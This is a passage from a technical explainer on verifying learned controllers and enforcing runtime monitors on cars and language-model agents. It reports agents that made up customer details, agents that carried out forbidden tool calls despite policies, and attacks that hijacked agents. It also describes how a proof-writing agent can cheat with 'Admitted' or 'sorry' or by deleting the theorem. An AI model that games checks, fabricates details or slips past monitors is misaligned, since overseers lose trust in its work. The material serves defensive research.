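At each split, CLIPPER estimates which state or neuron to split to tighten the bounds most. On these problems it always chose a state. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that most of the looseness comes from approximating the equations of motion. In one controller with 500 neurons, only seven could be either on or off during the first pass, so there was little to gain by splitting them. This may not hold for larger networks. The finding also concerns only how tightly a program can bound the equations, not how accurately they describe a real car.

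Whether a property holds can depend on how the model treats time. CLIPPER models each system as moving in a straight line between control steps. Three of the properties that tools had proved for continuous motion are false in this model, two about a cart on a spring and one about a pendulum. Both sets of results are correct, because the two models describe different systems.

### Invariants and barrier certificates

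A reachable set usually covers a fixed number of seconds, while an invariant can cover a trip of any length. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, give three conditions for using one to prove safety:

- The set contains every starting state.
- Every permitted step from a state in the set leads to a state in the set.
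- The set contains no unsafe state.

For our car, |x| ≤ 5 meets the second condition because 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5. The car starts within 5 metres of its target, which meets the first. The safe-distance formula requires 40.4 metres when both cars travel at 20 m/s, so with a target of 45.4 metres the gap never falls below that distance, and the third condition holds too. (The 2-metre rule needs a target of 47.4 metres.)

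If the network's error can be as large as 1.5 metres, the invariant widens to 7.5 metres, since 0.8 × 7.5 + 1.5 = 7.5. The target then has to be 47.9 metres, and the proof about the network has to cover deviations of up to 7.5 metres instead of 5.

A set can fail the second condition even though the system is safe. For instance, |x| ≤ 4 is not an invariant, because a car that is 4 metres off can be 4.2 metres off one step later. A failed check may therefore mean only that a different set is needed.

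This example leaves the cars' speeds out of the state. A car that is 5 metres too far back may close 2 metres in one second, which takes a speed of 22 m/s. At that speed the safe distance is 52.4 metres, more than the actual gap. A full proof has to include both cars' speeds, which makes the invariant a region in three dimensions.

A barrier certificate describes such a region with a function B. B must be zero or less in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state, and no permitted step may take it from zero or less to a positive value. For our car, B(x) = x² − 25 works. When time is continuous, the last condition holds if B is falling wherever it equals zero. If x changes at a rate of −0.2x + w, where w is at most 0.9 in size, then at x = 5 the rate of change of B is 2 × 5 × (−1 + w), which is at most −1. The car therefore can't cross the boundary, and a program can prove this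 without solving the equations of motion.

### Lyapunov functions

An invariant shows that the car stays within limits, but not that it settles at the target gap. To prove that it settles, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of remaining energy. V must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must decrease at every step that starts away from the target.

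Without errors, V(x) = x² meets these conditions for our car, because each step multiplies it by 0.64. With errors of up to 1 metre, V is certain to decrease only when the car is more than 5 metres from its target. The proof then shows that the car gets arbitrarily close to this 5-metre band and cannot leave once inside. A car that starts 20 metres too far back will be within 6 metres of its target after 13 steps.

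A system that settles at its target can still crash on the way there. But if V never increases, every set of states where V is at most c is invariant, so a system that starts in the set stays there. Engineers can therefore look for a value of c whose set includes the starting states and excludes the crash states. The same function then proves that the system settles at the target and that it doesn't crash.

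### Supermartingales for random disturbances

Suppose instead that w is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and follows a normal distribution. It then has no upper limit, so no bounded set is an invariant. Engineers can still limit the probability of a crash if they find a function M with these properties:

- M is never negative.
- M is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
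- From every safe state, the expected value of M after one step is at most its current value plus a constant c.

The probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is then at most M(start) + n × c. If c is zero, M is a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average, and the probability is at most M(start) for a trip of any length. For example, if such an M starts at 0.1 and cannot be negative, it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1.

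Suppose a state is unsafe when the car is more than 5 metres off target. The function M(x) = x²/25 then has the first two properties. The expected value of the next x² is 0.64x² + 0.25, so M rises by at most 0.01 per step on average. If the car starts on target, the probability that it reaches an unsafe state within a minute (60 steps) is therefore at most 60%. This limit is correct but nearly useless, because the true probability is below one in a million. Using M(x) = x⁴/625 instead lowers the limit to 5.5%. Much of the work is finding a function that gives a good limit, and researchers often train a network to do it.

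The third condition also assumes that the error w averages zero. If ten seconds of glare push every estimate in the same direction, that assumption fails during that time, and the limit doesn't apply.

### Checking a trained certificate

A learned certificate is not proven valid until a verifier has checked it, because training uses only a sample of states and the conditions must hold in all of them. Usually, a program trains a candidate on sampled states, and a verifier searches for a state that violates one of the conditions. If the verifier finds one, the program adds it to the sample and trains again. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid regardless of how the program found it.

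For a Lyapunov function V represented by a neural network, the verifier must show that V(next x) − V(x) is negative. This expression contains the controller, the equations of motion and two copies of V. Ladner and colleagues note that the new version of the VNN-LIB format can express such repeated uses of one network, which the old version could not.

The check is hardest near the target, where V decreases so little that even slightly loose bounds hide the decrease. Engineers often exclude a small region around the target and accept the weaker conclusion that the car reaches that region. With a random disturbance, the verifier also needs an upper bound on the average of M. It can divide the disturbance's range into pieces, multiply the highest value of M on each piece by that piece's probability, and add the results.

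### Contracts between separately verified parts

The 1-metre limit on w covers the whole chain from camera to brakes, and different companies may make those parts. With assume-guarantee contracts, each maker can verify its own part:

| Part | Assumes | Promises |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and perception network | The light and weather are within stated limits | The estimated gap is within 1 m of the true gap |
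| Controller | The estimated deviation is at most 6 m | The command is within 0.5 m of the ideal correction for that estimate |
| Engine and brakes | The command is at most 1.7 m per step | The car moves within 0.3 m of the command |

The ideal correction is a fifth of the deviation, so a 1-metre error in the estimate changes the correction by 0.2 metres. The total error is at most 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1 metre, as the invariant requires. The assumptions have to match as well. If the true deviation is at most 5 metres, the estimate is at most 6 metres, and the command is at most 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 = 1.7 metres.

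The proof uses induction over time. The deviation starts within 5 metres, and if it is within 5 metres at one step, the contracts keep it there at the next. This avoids circular reasoning, even though the controller's guarantee depends on the deviation staying within 5 metres, which in turn depends on the controller. The only assumptions left are about the light, the weather and the car in front. A new camera with a 2-metre error would raise the total to 1.2 metres and widen the invariant to 6 metres. The controller's maker would then have to extend its proof to estimates of up to 8 metres.

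Zhou and Tripakis use a program to find the contract between a network and its surroundings. Suppose the candidate set is slightly larger, |x| ≤ 6, with the same 1-metre error. The program begins with the whole set, for which the correction lies between −2.2 and 2.2 metres. Combining the two ranges gives deviations of up to 8.2 metres, more than the 6 allowed, so the check fails and the program halves the set. In the piece from 5.25 to 6, the correction lies between −2.2 and −0.05, so the next deviation is between 3.05 and 5.95, and the check succeeds. The program keeps halving the pieces that fail until all pass, which takes eight pieces. The list of pieces, each with its range of corrections, is the contract. A network verifier computes the ranges, and a general-purpose logic solver checks the motion.

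They tested this on networks that steer a point across a plane. The check took at most about five seconds with two layers of 1,024 neurons. When they gave the logic solver the whole problem at once, it ran out of time after an hour on every network with more than 56 neurons per layer. The program also detected that the candidate set was not an invariant for one of the 18 networks. However, the equations of motion were very simple, and people had to supply the candidate set.

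### A neural driver in KeYmaera X

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies an invariant to a car whose speed varies. The state includes the positions and speeds of our car and the car in front. As in the safe-distance formula, the invariant requires that our car would stop behind the front car if both braked now. The control rule permits any acceleration that leaves our car able to stop in time at the next decision. Otherwise, our car must brake.

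KeYmaera X proved that a car obeying this rule never hits the car ahead, on a trip of any length. The check took about 15 seconds. The proof allows the reaction time and the braking force to vary within stated limits.

This reduces verifying a trip of unlimited length to checking that the network chooses an action the rule permits in every state in the invariant. Prebet and colleagues trained a network in a public highway simulator to choose between braking, holding speed and accelerating. Their verifier found 14,917 regions of states in which the network breaks the rule. When they started simulations from these regions in ordinary traffic, the car crashed 538 times. In a separate test, the car in front braked hard, and the network's car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, even though it started each run from a random state in which it could still have stopped. Cars in the simulator rarely brake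 hard, so the network had little opportunity to learn how to respond.

A second, smaller network, trained with many more emergency stops, had no crashes in 1,000 test runs in which the car in front braked. The verifier still found 11,059 bad regions. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the car in front braked, so the 1,000 clean runs had given a false impression of safety. The control rule has been proved safe, but neither network has.

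The work also exposed differences between the written specification and the simulator. In the specification, the "brake" action slows the car. In the simulator's default setting, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. The researchers had to change this setting before their proof could apply to the simulated car. In 221 of the later crashes, braking immediately didn't prevent the crash, which seemed to contradict the proof. The simulator was calculating the motion in steps that were too coarse, and these crashes disappeared with finer steps.

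### Replacing the camera with a generative network

All the proofs above assume that the controller gets exact measurements or that their error is limited. A proof that includes the camera needs a description of the pictures the camera can take from each position. In 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford tried this approach on an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network estimates from a picture how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and a simple rule uses these estimates to set the steering.

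The researchers trained a second network, a generator, on pictures from a flight simulator. Given a position, a heading and a few extra numbers that vary the scene, it produces a plausible picture. They connected the generator's output to the first network's input, so the combined network takes only those few numbers as input and computes the pixels as an intermediate result. They then divided the possible positions and headings into small cells, bounded the steering for each cell, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. This proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre.

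As with the generated pictures of vehicles in the verification competition, the proof covers only images the generator can produce, which may not include a wet runway. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how many of a chosen set of images closely resemble one the generator can produce. This test is useful, but its result describes only the chosen images, which came from a simulator and had just 128 pixels each. Unrealistic generated images are less of a problem than missing ones, because they can only make the proof harder to find.

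In 2025 Cai, Fan and Bak applied the idea to the taxiing aircraft and to a car that brakes for a stopped obstacle. To reduce the build-up of excess, they joined up to three steps of the loop into one large network before computing bounds. For the car, they divided the combinations of distance up to 60 metres and speed up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. With a controller that decides 20 times a second, simulation found crashes starting from 3,463 cells, the verifier proved 2,669 safe, and the other 3,868 were unresolved.

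Akinwande and colleagues settled another 1,116 of the open cells with CLIPPER. For 1,105 of these, they only had to calculate that the modelled car would slow down and stop in time even if the network never braked. Analysing the network settled only 11 more, which shows how hard it still is to handle camera input with these methods. The four extra numbers that vary the picture were no larger than 0.01. Generators usually take numbers from a much wider range, so the proofs probably cover only a small part of the images this one can produce.

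*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) leaves out the images and assumes the error in the estimated position stays within a stated limit. This is again a perception contract, and someone still has to justify the limit. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026) describes a project on an underwater vehicle that follows pipes using sonar. The team verified parts of the closed loop and the network that interprets the sonar, and used simulation to validate its model.

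### Searching for crashes in simulation

When a system is too complicated for any of these proofs, engineers can still search for failures, which is called falsification. Scenic, a programming language from 2019, lets them describe a family of scenes in a few lines, such as a car 20 to 60 metres ahead, in any common colour, at any time between dawn and dusk. VerifAI, a toolkit from the same year, runs scenes from the family in a simulator and uses the specification's numerical margin to choose the next ones. If the margin is smaller at sunset than at noon, it can run more scenes with a low sun.

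In 2020 Daniel Fremont and colleagues used both tools on an experimental taxiing system from Boeing, which does the same task as the aircraft in the Stanford study but uses a different network. They found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centre line or left the runway. They grouped the failures by cause and retrained the network, which eliminated several of the failures.

The search works with any simulator and needs no equations for the network or the camera. If the simulator is accurate, any failure the search finds gives engineers something definite to fix. When a simulated run breaks the specification, CORA recomputes the run with reachable sets before reporting a violation, which guards against numerical errors like those in the highway simulator. A search that finds no failures does not prove that the system meets its specification, but it is stronger evidence if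 the program looked for small margins than if it chose scenes at random.

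## Enforcing a specification while the system runs

When engineers cannot prove enough about a learned controller, they can leave it unverified and add a runtime monitor, a small program that checks the running system and can overrule the controller. They then have to prove only that the monitor intervenes early enough and that whatever takes over is safe.

### A proven backup for an unproven controller

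Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known version of this design, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. An advanced controller, which nobody has to verify, normally runs the system. A simpler backup controller comes with a proof that it keeps the system safe if it takes over in certain states, called recoverable states. At every check, a switch selects which controller is in charge.

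For our car, the backup follows the braking rule that goes with the safe-distance formula and brakes at 4 m/s² or more. When both cars travel at 20 m/s, the recoverable states are those with a gap of at least 40.4 metres. At a gap of 15 metres, the cars won't collide as long as the front car keeps going, but this backup cannot prevent a collision if the front car brakes hard. Switching to the backup at that gap would therefore be too late.

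The learned controller may therefore stay in charge only if the state will still be recoverable at the next check, whatever the network does until then. If the switch enforces this, the backup always starts from a state it can handle. The set of recoverable states is then an invariant of the whole system, and the proof doesn't depend on the network's weights.

The safe distance of 40.4 metres assumes that our car accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² for up to half a second before the brakes respond. That half second includes the 0.1 seconds between checks and up to 0.4 seconds for the brakes to respond. If the network could accelerate the car at 4 m/s², the safe distance would be 46 metres, so the monitor must either use that larger distance or cap the network's commands at 2 m/s².

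### Where to switch

Suppose a radar measures the gap with an error of at most 2 metres. The true gap is then at least the reading minus 2 metres, so the learned controller may drive only when the reading is 42.4 metres or more.

- At a reading of 48 metres, the true gap is at least 46 metres, and the learned controller stays in charge.
- At a reading of 42 metres, the true gap could be as small as 40 metres, and the monitor hands over to braking. The gap is probably fine, since it could also be 44 metres, but the monitor cannot rule out the bad case.

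The 2-metre rule raises the threshold to 44.4 metres, which doesn't change either decision. The monitor also has to recalculate the threshold as the speeds change and allow for errors in measuring them. If the front car might be 1 m/s slower than measured, the threshold rises by another 2.4 metres.

A single threshold can make control switch back and forth. If the true gap stays at 42 metres, the readings vary between 40 and 44, and the car may brake and release several times a second. To prevent this, engineers usually require a larger reading, say 46 metres, before the learned controller takes over again.

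A better backup lets the monitor switch to it later. If the brakes were guaranteed to slow the car at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance would fall from 40.4 to 22 metres. The guarantee would have to hold on every road where the car uses the monitor, including wet ones, so it depends as much on the world model as on the brakes.

### If the sensor limit is false

Suppose the radar reads 44 metres when the true gap is 38. The monitor leaves the learned controller in charge, as it was proved to do. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and ours makes only the minimum response the rules allow, our car hits it at about 4.4 m/s, or 16 km/h.

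A second sensor can reveal some of these errors. If the radar and the camera are each within 2 metres of the truth, their readings cannot differ by more than 4 metres. A difference of 5 metres proves that at least one is off by more than 2 metres, and the monitor can brake without knowing which. But if heavy rain makes both overestimate the gap by 6 metres, their readings agree and the monitor detects no error. For the same reason, a monitor that relies only on the perception network to measure the gap offers little protection against that network's mistakes.

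### What caution costs

The safety margin takes up road space. At 20 m/s, adding 2 metres for sensor error reduces lane capacity from the earlier figure of 1,590 cars an hour to about 1,520, and adding 10 metres reduces it to 1,300. The monitor also brakes in many situations that would have ended safely without braking, each time risking a collision from behind.

The learned controller's skill only matters where the monitor lets it drive. If it is best at following smoothly from 30 metres, passengers will never experience that, because the backup takes over first. Some systems also lack an easy backup. An aircraft can't stop the way a car can, so its backup must be able to fly a safe route and eventually land.

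### Shields and small corrections

Handing over control completely is often unnecessary. A shield instead checks each action and replaces only the unsafe ones. A program computes the shield in advance from a model of the system.

A toy version of car following shows the method. The state is a pair of whole numbers, (gap, closing speed). At each step the gap shrinks by the closing speed, and then the controller lowers the closing speed by one, keeps it the same, or raises it by one. A gap of zero or less is a crash. The program starts with all states that aren't crashes and repeatedly deletes those where every action leads to a crash or to a deleted state.

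The program first deletes (1, 1) and (2, 2), because the next step brings the gap to zero. It then deletes (3, 2), because even braking leads to (1, 1). It keeps (4, 2), because braking leads to (2, 1) and then (1, 0), where the car can stay forever. When it can delete no more states, it lists the actions that lead to remaining states. At (4, 2) the shield allows only braking. At (6, 2) it allows braking or keeping the speed, but not accelerating. If the front car can also act, the program keeps a state only if one of our actions leads to a remaining state whatever the front car does.

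The table grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 values each for the gap and the two cars' speeds, it covers a million states. Adding a second car ahead, with its own gap and speed, raises this to ten billion. The shield can also fail if its model is inaccurate.

For continuous commands such as acceleration, a control barrier function can do a similar job. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes using one in laboratories where an AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. The engineer chooses a function h that is zero or more in safe states. At every moment, a program picks the command closest to the AI's from those that keep h from falling too fast.

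Suppose our car should stay at least two seconds behind the car in front, so h = g − 2v for gap g and speed v, and h may fall by at most half its current value per second. With both cars at 20 m/s and a gap of 44 metres, h is 4, so it may fall by at most 2 metres per second, which is how fast it falls if our car accelerates at 1 m/s². The program therefore reduces a network command of 2 m/s² to 1 m/s², but sends a command of 0.5 m/s² unchanged.

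This h is flawed because it can require harder braking than most cars can manage. If the car in front is standing still 40 metres away, for example, keeping h from going negative requires braking at 10 m/s². *Safe-SDL* explains that a barrier function is valid only if every safe state has a permitted command that keeps h from going negative. This is the same as the Simplex condition, which requires the safe set to contain only states from which the system can stay safe.

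### Rules for agents that call tools

*Safe-SDL* calls for such checks because a language model can write an experimental procedure that is valid code but dangerous in the laboratory. The same concern applies to language-model agents that work entirely in software. These agents act by calling tools, such as a program that sends an email or books a flight. Each call passes through ordinary code before it takes effect, so a monitor can check it there.

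A monitor can enforce the earlier rule that an agent must never make a payment before the user has confirmed it. The monitor keeps a list of confirmed payments. When the agent tries to pay £80 on invoice 17, the monitor checks the list for an unused confirmation with that invoice number and amount. If there is one, the monitor lets the call through and marks the confirmation as used, so the agent can't pay twice. Otherwise it blocks the call. The list must be stored where the agent can't edit it.

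A monitor like this can enforce safety properties because it can stop the first call that would break the rule. It cannot enforce a requirement such as "the agent eventually sends a receipt", because at any moment the agent might still send one later.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for such rules. Each rule consists of a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response. For example, under one rule, an agent that is about to transfer money has to wait for the user's approval if the recipient isn't a family member. A rule can also stop the task, carry out a predefined action or have the language model reconsider. Asking for approval only helps if users read the requests, and they tend to stop reading when there are many.

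Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. The first wrote and ran Python code in response to 750 risky requests. It tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. In two of the 25 risk categories, the code did not contain the relevant flaw. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91% of attempts. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, about one in six, and let them run. The test favoured AgentSpec because the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks.

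The second agent controlled a simulated household robot. Without rules, it completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, such as those likely to break something. Adding rules reduced this to zero and lowered its success on harmless tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. The third agent drove a simulated car through eight scenarios based on traffic-law violations, and with rules it obeyed the law in every run. Checking a rule took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the code agent averaged 25 seconds per task.

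One of the driving rules is close to our example. When the vehicle in front is less than 10 metres away, the rule sets the following distance in the car's planning software to 10 metres and changes some other settings. Under the braking assumptions used here, 10 metres is enough only up to about 28 km/h, so at 72 km/h the rule would trigger far too late, even though the monitor would apply it correctly.

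### Proving the policy code

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a formal proof, which the AgentSpec rules lacked. A language model turns a request such as "the agent cannot email anyone outside the company" into a Python function that approves or rejects an action. It also writes conditions for the function's inputs and for its result. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove that whenever the inputs meet their conditions, the result meets its own. If the proof fails, the language model revises the code. Once the proof succeeds, the function checks each action before the agent carries it out.

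The function needs inputs such as a list of recipients, and another language model extracts these from the agent's text. Nobody has proved anything about that step. As with the car's radar, an error here means the verified code applies its rules correctly to wrong data. When tested on rules about what different users may do on websites, VeriGuard with Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 1% of the forbidden actions, and 5% of the actions it blocked were ones the rules allowed.

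On a benchmark of attacks that try to hijack an agent, VeriGuard cut the average success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 52% to zero. The proof step contributed little to this reduction. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the success rate reached zero before they added the proof step. A simpler guard, which just asked a language model whether each action was allowed, also stopped every attack, but the agent finished only 40% of its legitimate tasks with that guard, compared with 63% with VeriGuard.

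How the monitor responds to a violation made a large difference:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

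If the system only explains why an action is forbidden, the agent still decides whether to take it, and sometimes does. Blocking the action as well prevents this, and the agent can still use the explanation to look for a permitted way to finish the task.

### The verifier tax

Blocking unsafe calls is less useful if the agent then fails at its task or finds another unsafe route. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this with τ-bench, which simulates customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. It counted a success as safe only if the agent broke no procedural rule, such as verifying the customer's identity before changing an order.

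They compared three designs. In the first, a language model called tools directly. The second added a planning step and a verifier that reviewed each action. The third also gave the verifier the company's rules. The same model played every role, so the verifier was a prompted language model with no proof that its decisions were correct. After a rejection the agent could try again, but the third rejected attempt in a row was allowed anyway. This happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs.

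The models were GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, two open models with about 20 and 9 billion parameters. Across 2,970 runs, the results without a verifier and with the full one were:

| Model and setting | All successes, no verifier | Safe successes, no verifier | All successes, full verifier | Safe successes, full verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
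| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier caught up to 94% of non-compliant calls, but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, design and setting. The exception was GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, which reached 5.3% with the verifier that lacked the company's rules.

Without a verifier, the agents hardly ever completed tasks safely. When Sah and colleagues added one, safe success never fell, and in some settings it rose slightly. The "tax" in the paper's title is the extra computation, as the designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

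Most violations involved agents that made up identifying details instead of getting them from the customer or the company's records. The verifier was poorly equipped to catch this because it was instructed to approve searches for customer records, which was one place agents used invented details, and it had no reliable way to trace where a detail came from. Sah and colleagues suggest that an ordinary program should do this tracing, by accepting a customer number only if it appeared in an earlier tool result. A monitor can enforce this kind of precise rule about a sequence of calls.

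The agents also rarely recovered from a rejection, but they often failed without one too. Runs with no rejections or technical errors succeeded 21.3% of the time, and runs with rejections but no technical errors succeeded 18.7% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence about small models with an unreliable verifier than about blocking in general.

### Results with stronger models

Larger models have done much better under enforcement. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which applies rules about the order of tool calls as the model writes each call. If a call would break a rule, Agent-C steers the model to a compliant one instead of rejecting the finished call. According to Dantas and colleagues, this raised the share of runs that followed the rules to 100% for two 2025 models, from 83.7% for GPT-5 and 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's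 task success also rose, from 66.1% to 70.6%.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also finds that checks can help an agent finish its task. Its monitor runs small Python tests on a call's arguments and the current contents of a database. Some forbidden calls would have quietly changed the database and made the task impossible, so blocking them raised both safety and success.

Telling a strong model the rules is not enough to make it follow them. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a frontier agent with the policy in its instructions still carried out forbidden calls in 13% to 15% of the threatening scenarios, and refused about 9% of harmless requests. A separate guard model, trained against increasingly difficult attacks, reduced the success rate of attacks to about 8%. A trained guard can judge context that is hard to put into a formula, but it offers no guarantee, and an 8% success rate is still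 high when an attacker can try repeatedly.

### Checking whole plans

For software agents, the backup is usually to do nothing, which is often but not always safe. Suppose an agent has to move a customer to another flight. It cancels the old booking, and then the monitor blocks the purchase of the new one because the customer hasn't confirmed the price. Both decisions follow the rules, but the customer now has no flight. Because the monitor checks only one call at a time, it allowed the agent to enter a state from which it cannot recover.

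The remedy is to check the plan before the first irreversible step. This is easiest when a developer has fixed the possible steps in advance, as a diagram of which step can follow which. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, which checks every path through such a diagram. It found structural faults in about a quarter of the 18 workflows tested, and more than half failed a rule requiring human approval. Checks took less than a second for diagrams with up to 5,000 steps.

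Most agents choose their next step only after seeing the result of the last one, so no complete diagram of their steps exists. According to Dantas and colleagues, systems that verify generated plans have handled plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task can take hundreds. *Soteria* (2026) combines a verified plan with enforcement during execution, and tests this on four models, including Claude Opus 4.6. While auditing their results, the researchers found that they had encoded some rules wrongly and left others out, and had to correct them.

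Another option is to predict violations before they happen. ProbGuard, also in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, learns from past runs how likely each state is to lead to a violation. In simulated driving, it gave warnings up to 15.8 seconds ahead without false alarms. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agents still completed 80% of their tasks. Its predictions depend on future runs resembling the ones it learned from, which they may not do after a change of model.

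### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents. They graded nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine for rating confidence in a body of evidence. Two claims received "Moderate" and seven received "Very Low", which means that the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one.

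Two claims are rated "Moderate", and neither is about enforcement. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark, which dates from 2024 and covers the models of that time. The other is that language models usually write temporal-logic formulas with valid grammar, which is weak evidence that the formulas have the right meaning. The claim that monitors can achieve perfect compliance in restricted settings is rated "Very Low" because it rests on two studies in narrow domains.

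The verifier tax is also rated "Very Low" and is based on only one study. The survey's table states the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (the rate of safe success), but safe success never fell in the experiment. The survey is still right that blocking individual calls does not by itself produce safely completed tasks.

The ratings are fairly generous. GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low", but Dantas and colleagues started every claim at "High". The two "Moderate" claims each lost one level, so with the usual starting point they would be "Very Low". One person selected the studies, and a later check by three of the survey's authors found 11 eligible studies that had been missed. There is also too little information about overhead. Of the six enforcement systems whose overhead the survey compares, only AgentSpec has a figure in milliseconds.

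### Harms that a rule over tool calls cannot express

A monitor that checks only tool calls cannot detect harm caused by what the agent fails to say. *PROBE* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that quotes an itinerary without mentioning the fare class or the refund terms. The agent breaks the company's disclosure policy even if it makes only permitted calls and books the flight the customer asked for. To catch this, a monitor would have to determine whether anything in the conversation explains the refund terms, which again requires a language model or a person.

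The same is true of bad advice. An agent can persuade someone to stop taking a necessary medicine without calling a tool. A rule could also cover the agent's messages, but writing it would require defining harmful advice, the problem discussed earlier.

Other harms depend on facts outside the monitor's records. An email containing a colleague's address may be helpful or assist a stalker, and the call looks the same in both cases. A harmful project can also be split into many harmless-looking steps across several agents or accounts, so that no single monitor records enough to detect the harm.

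When a tool runs arbitrary code, a rule can forbid programs that contain a particular command for deleting files. But a program can delete files in countless other ways, and no algorithm can recognise all such programs without also rejecting some harmless ones. Running the code in an environment where it has no permission to delete anything is more reliable. The guarantee then depends on the software that enforces the permissions, which people can verify separately.

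## Using AI to write proofs, and deciding what must still be trusted

The monitor that brakes our car and the permission system that stops an agent from deleting files are both ordinary software. Researchers have known for decades how to prove such software correct, but until recently writing the proof took far more work than writing the code.

### The cost of a proof written by hand

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which keeps the programs on a computer apart. It has 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The original proof, finished in 2009, covered 7,500 of those lines and was 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) puts the effort at two person-years to design and write the kernel, 11 to prove it correct, and nine to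 build the tools the proof needed.

Most of the work went into invariants, in this case facts about the kernel's memory that every operation must preserve. The team needed more than 150, and many depended on one another, so a small change to the code could break many proofs. One new feature changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify.

Large programs therefore take disproportionately more effort to verify. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an analysis from early 2026, infers from limited data that the effort grows with the square of the code's length. At that rate, if verifying a kernel of 10,000 lines takes eight person-years, verifying Linux, which has about 40 million lines, would take 128 million person-years.

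HACMS, the DARPA programme mentioned earlier, tested whether verifying a few critical components could protect a whole vehicle. Professional attackers first spent six weeks with an ordinary quadcopter and its source code, and learned to take control of it in flight and crash the operator's computer. Researchers then rewrote much of the software in a language that rules out memory errors, and proved that the quadcopter ignores every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. The attackers had another six weeks and could not break in.

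In the next, harder test, the quadcopter's mission computer ran seL4 with two partitions, one for the critical code and one for Linux and an unverified camera program. The attackers began with full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. They destroyed the camera program during a flight, but they could not escape the partition or disrupt the flight. They also failed against a Boeing helicopter with a similar design.

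The programme showed that engineers do not have to verify everything. The camera software was still easy to attack, but attacks on it no longer endangered the flight. However, six weeks without a successful attack is only a test result, and the programme excluded faulty hardware and attackers with physical access.

### Accepting a proof from an author nobody trusts

In a formal proof, every step applies a rule from a fixed list. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step, so it doesn't matter whether the author was careless or hostile. Like a barrier certificate, the proof may be hard to find but is easy to check.

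Suppose our car's monitor acts on the smallest of its last few radar readings, so that a single reading that is too high cannot hide a small gap. A language model writes this function:

```
smallest(r):
    m = r[0]
    i = 1
    while i < length(r):
        if r[i] < m:
            m = r[i]
        i = i + 1
    return m
```

Under the specification, the result for any list with at least one reading must be no larger than any reading in the list, and it must be one of those readings.

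To prove this for lists of every length, the author needs an invariant for the loop. A suitable one is that, at the start of each pass, m is one of the first i readings and no larger than any of them. The proof then has four steps:

- Before the first pass, i is 1 and m is the first reading, so the invariant holds.
- Each pass preserves it. If the next reading is smaller than m, it becomes the new m, and it is also smaller than all the earlier readings. Otherwise m stays the same and is no larger than the new reading.
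- The loop must end, because i grows by one in each pass.
- When it ends, i equals the length of the list. The invariant then covers the whole list, which gives both parts of the specification.

Suppose the model had proposed a simpler invariant, that m is never larger than any reading in the whole list. With readings of 44, 41 and 43 metres, m starts at 44, which is larger than 41, so the first step of the proof is false. The checker rejects the proof even though the code is correct, and the model has to try again.

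*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) automates these attempts with Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. After each rejection, the agent receives the step that failed and the statement it still has to prove, and it can try up to thirty times. An agent can also cheat without writing a false step, either by using a keyword that leaves the proof unfinished, such as "Admitted" in Rocq or "sorry" in Lean (another proof assistant), or by deleting the theorem it was supposed to prove. The program around the agent checks for both.

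### What AI could prove by late 2026

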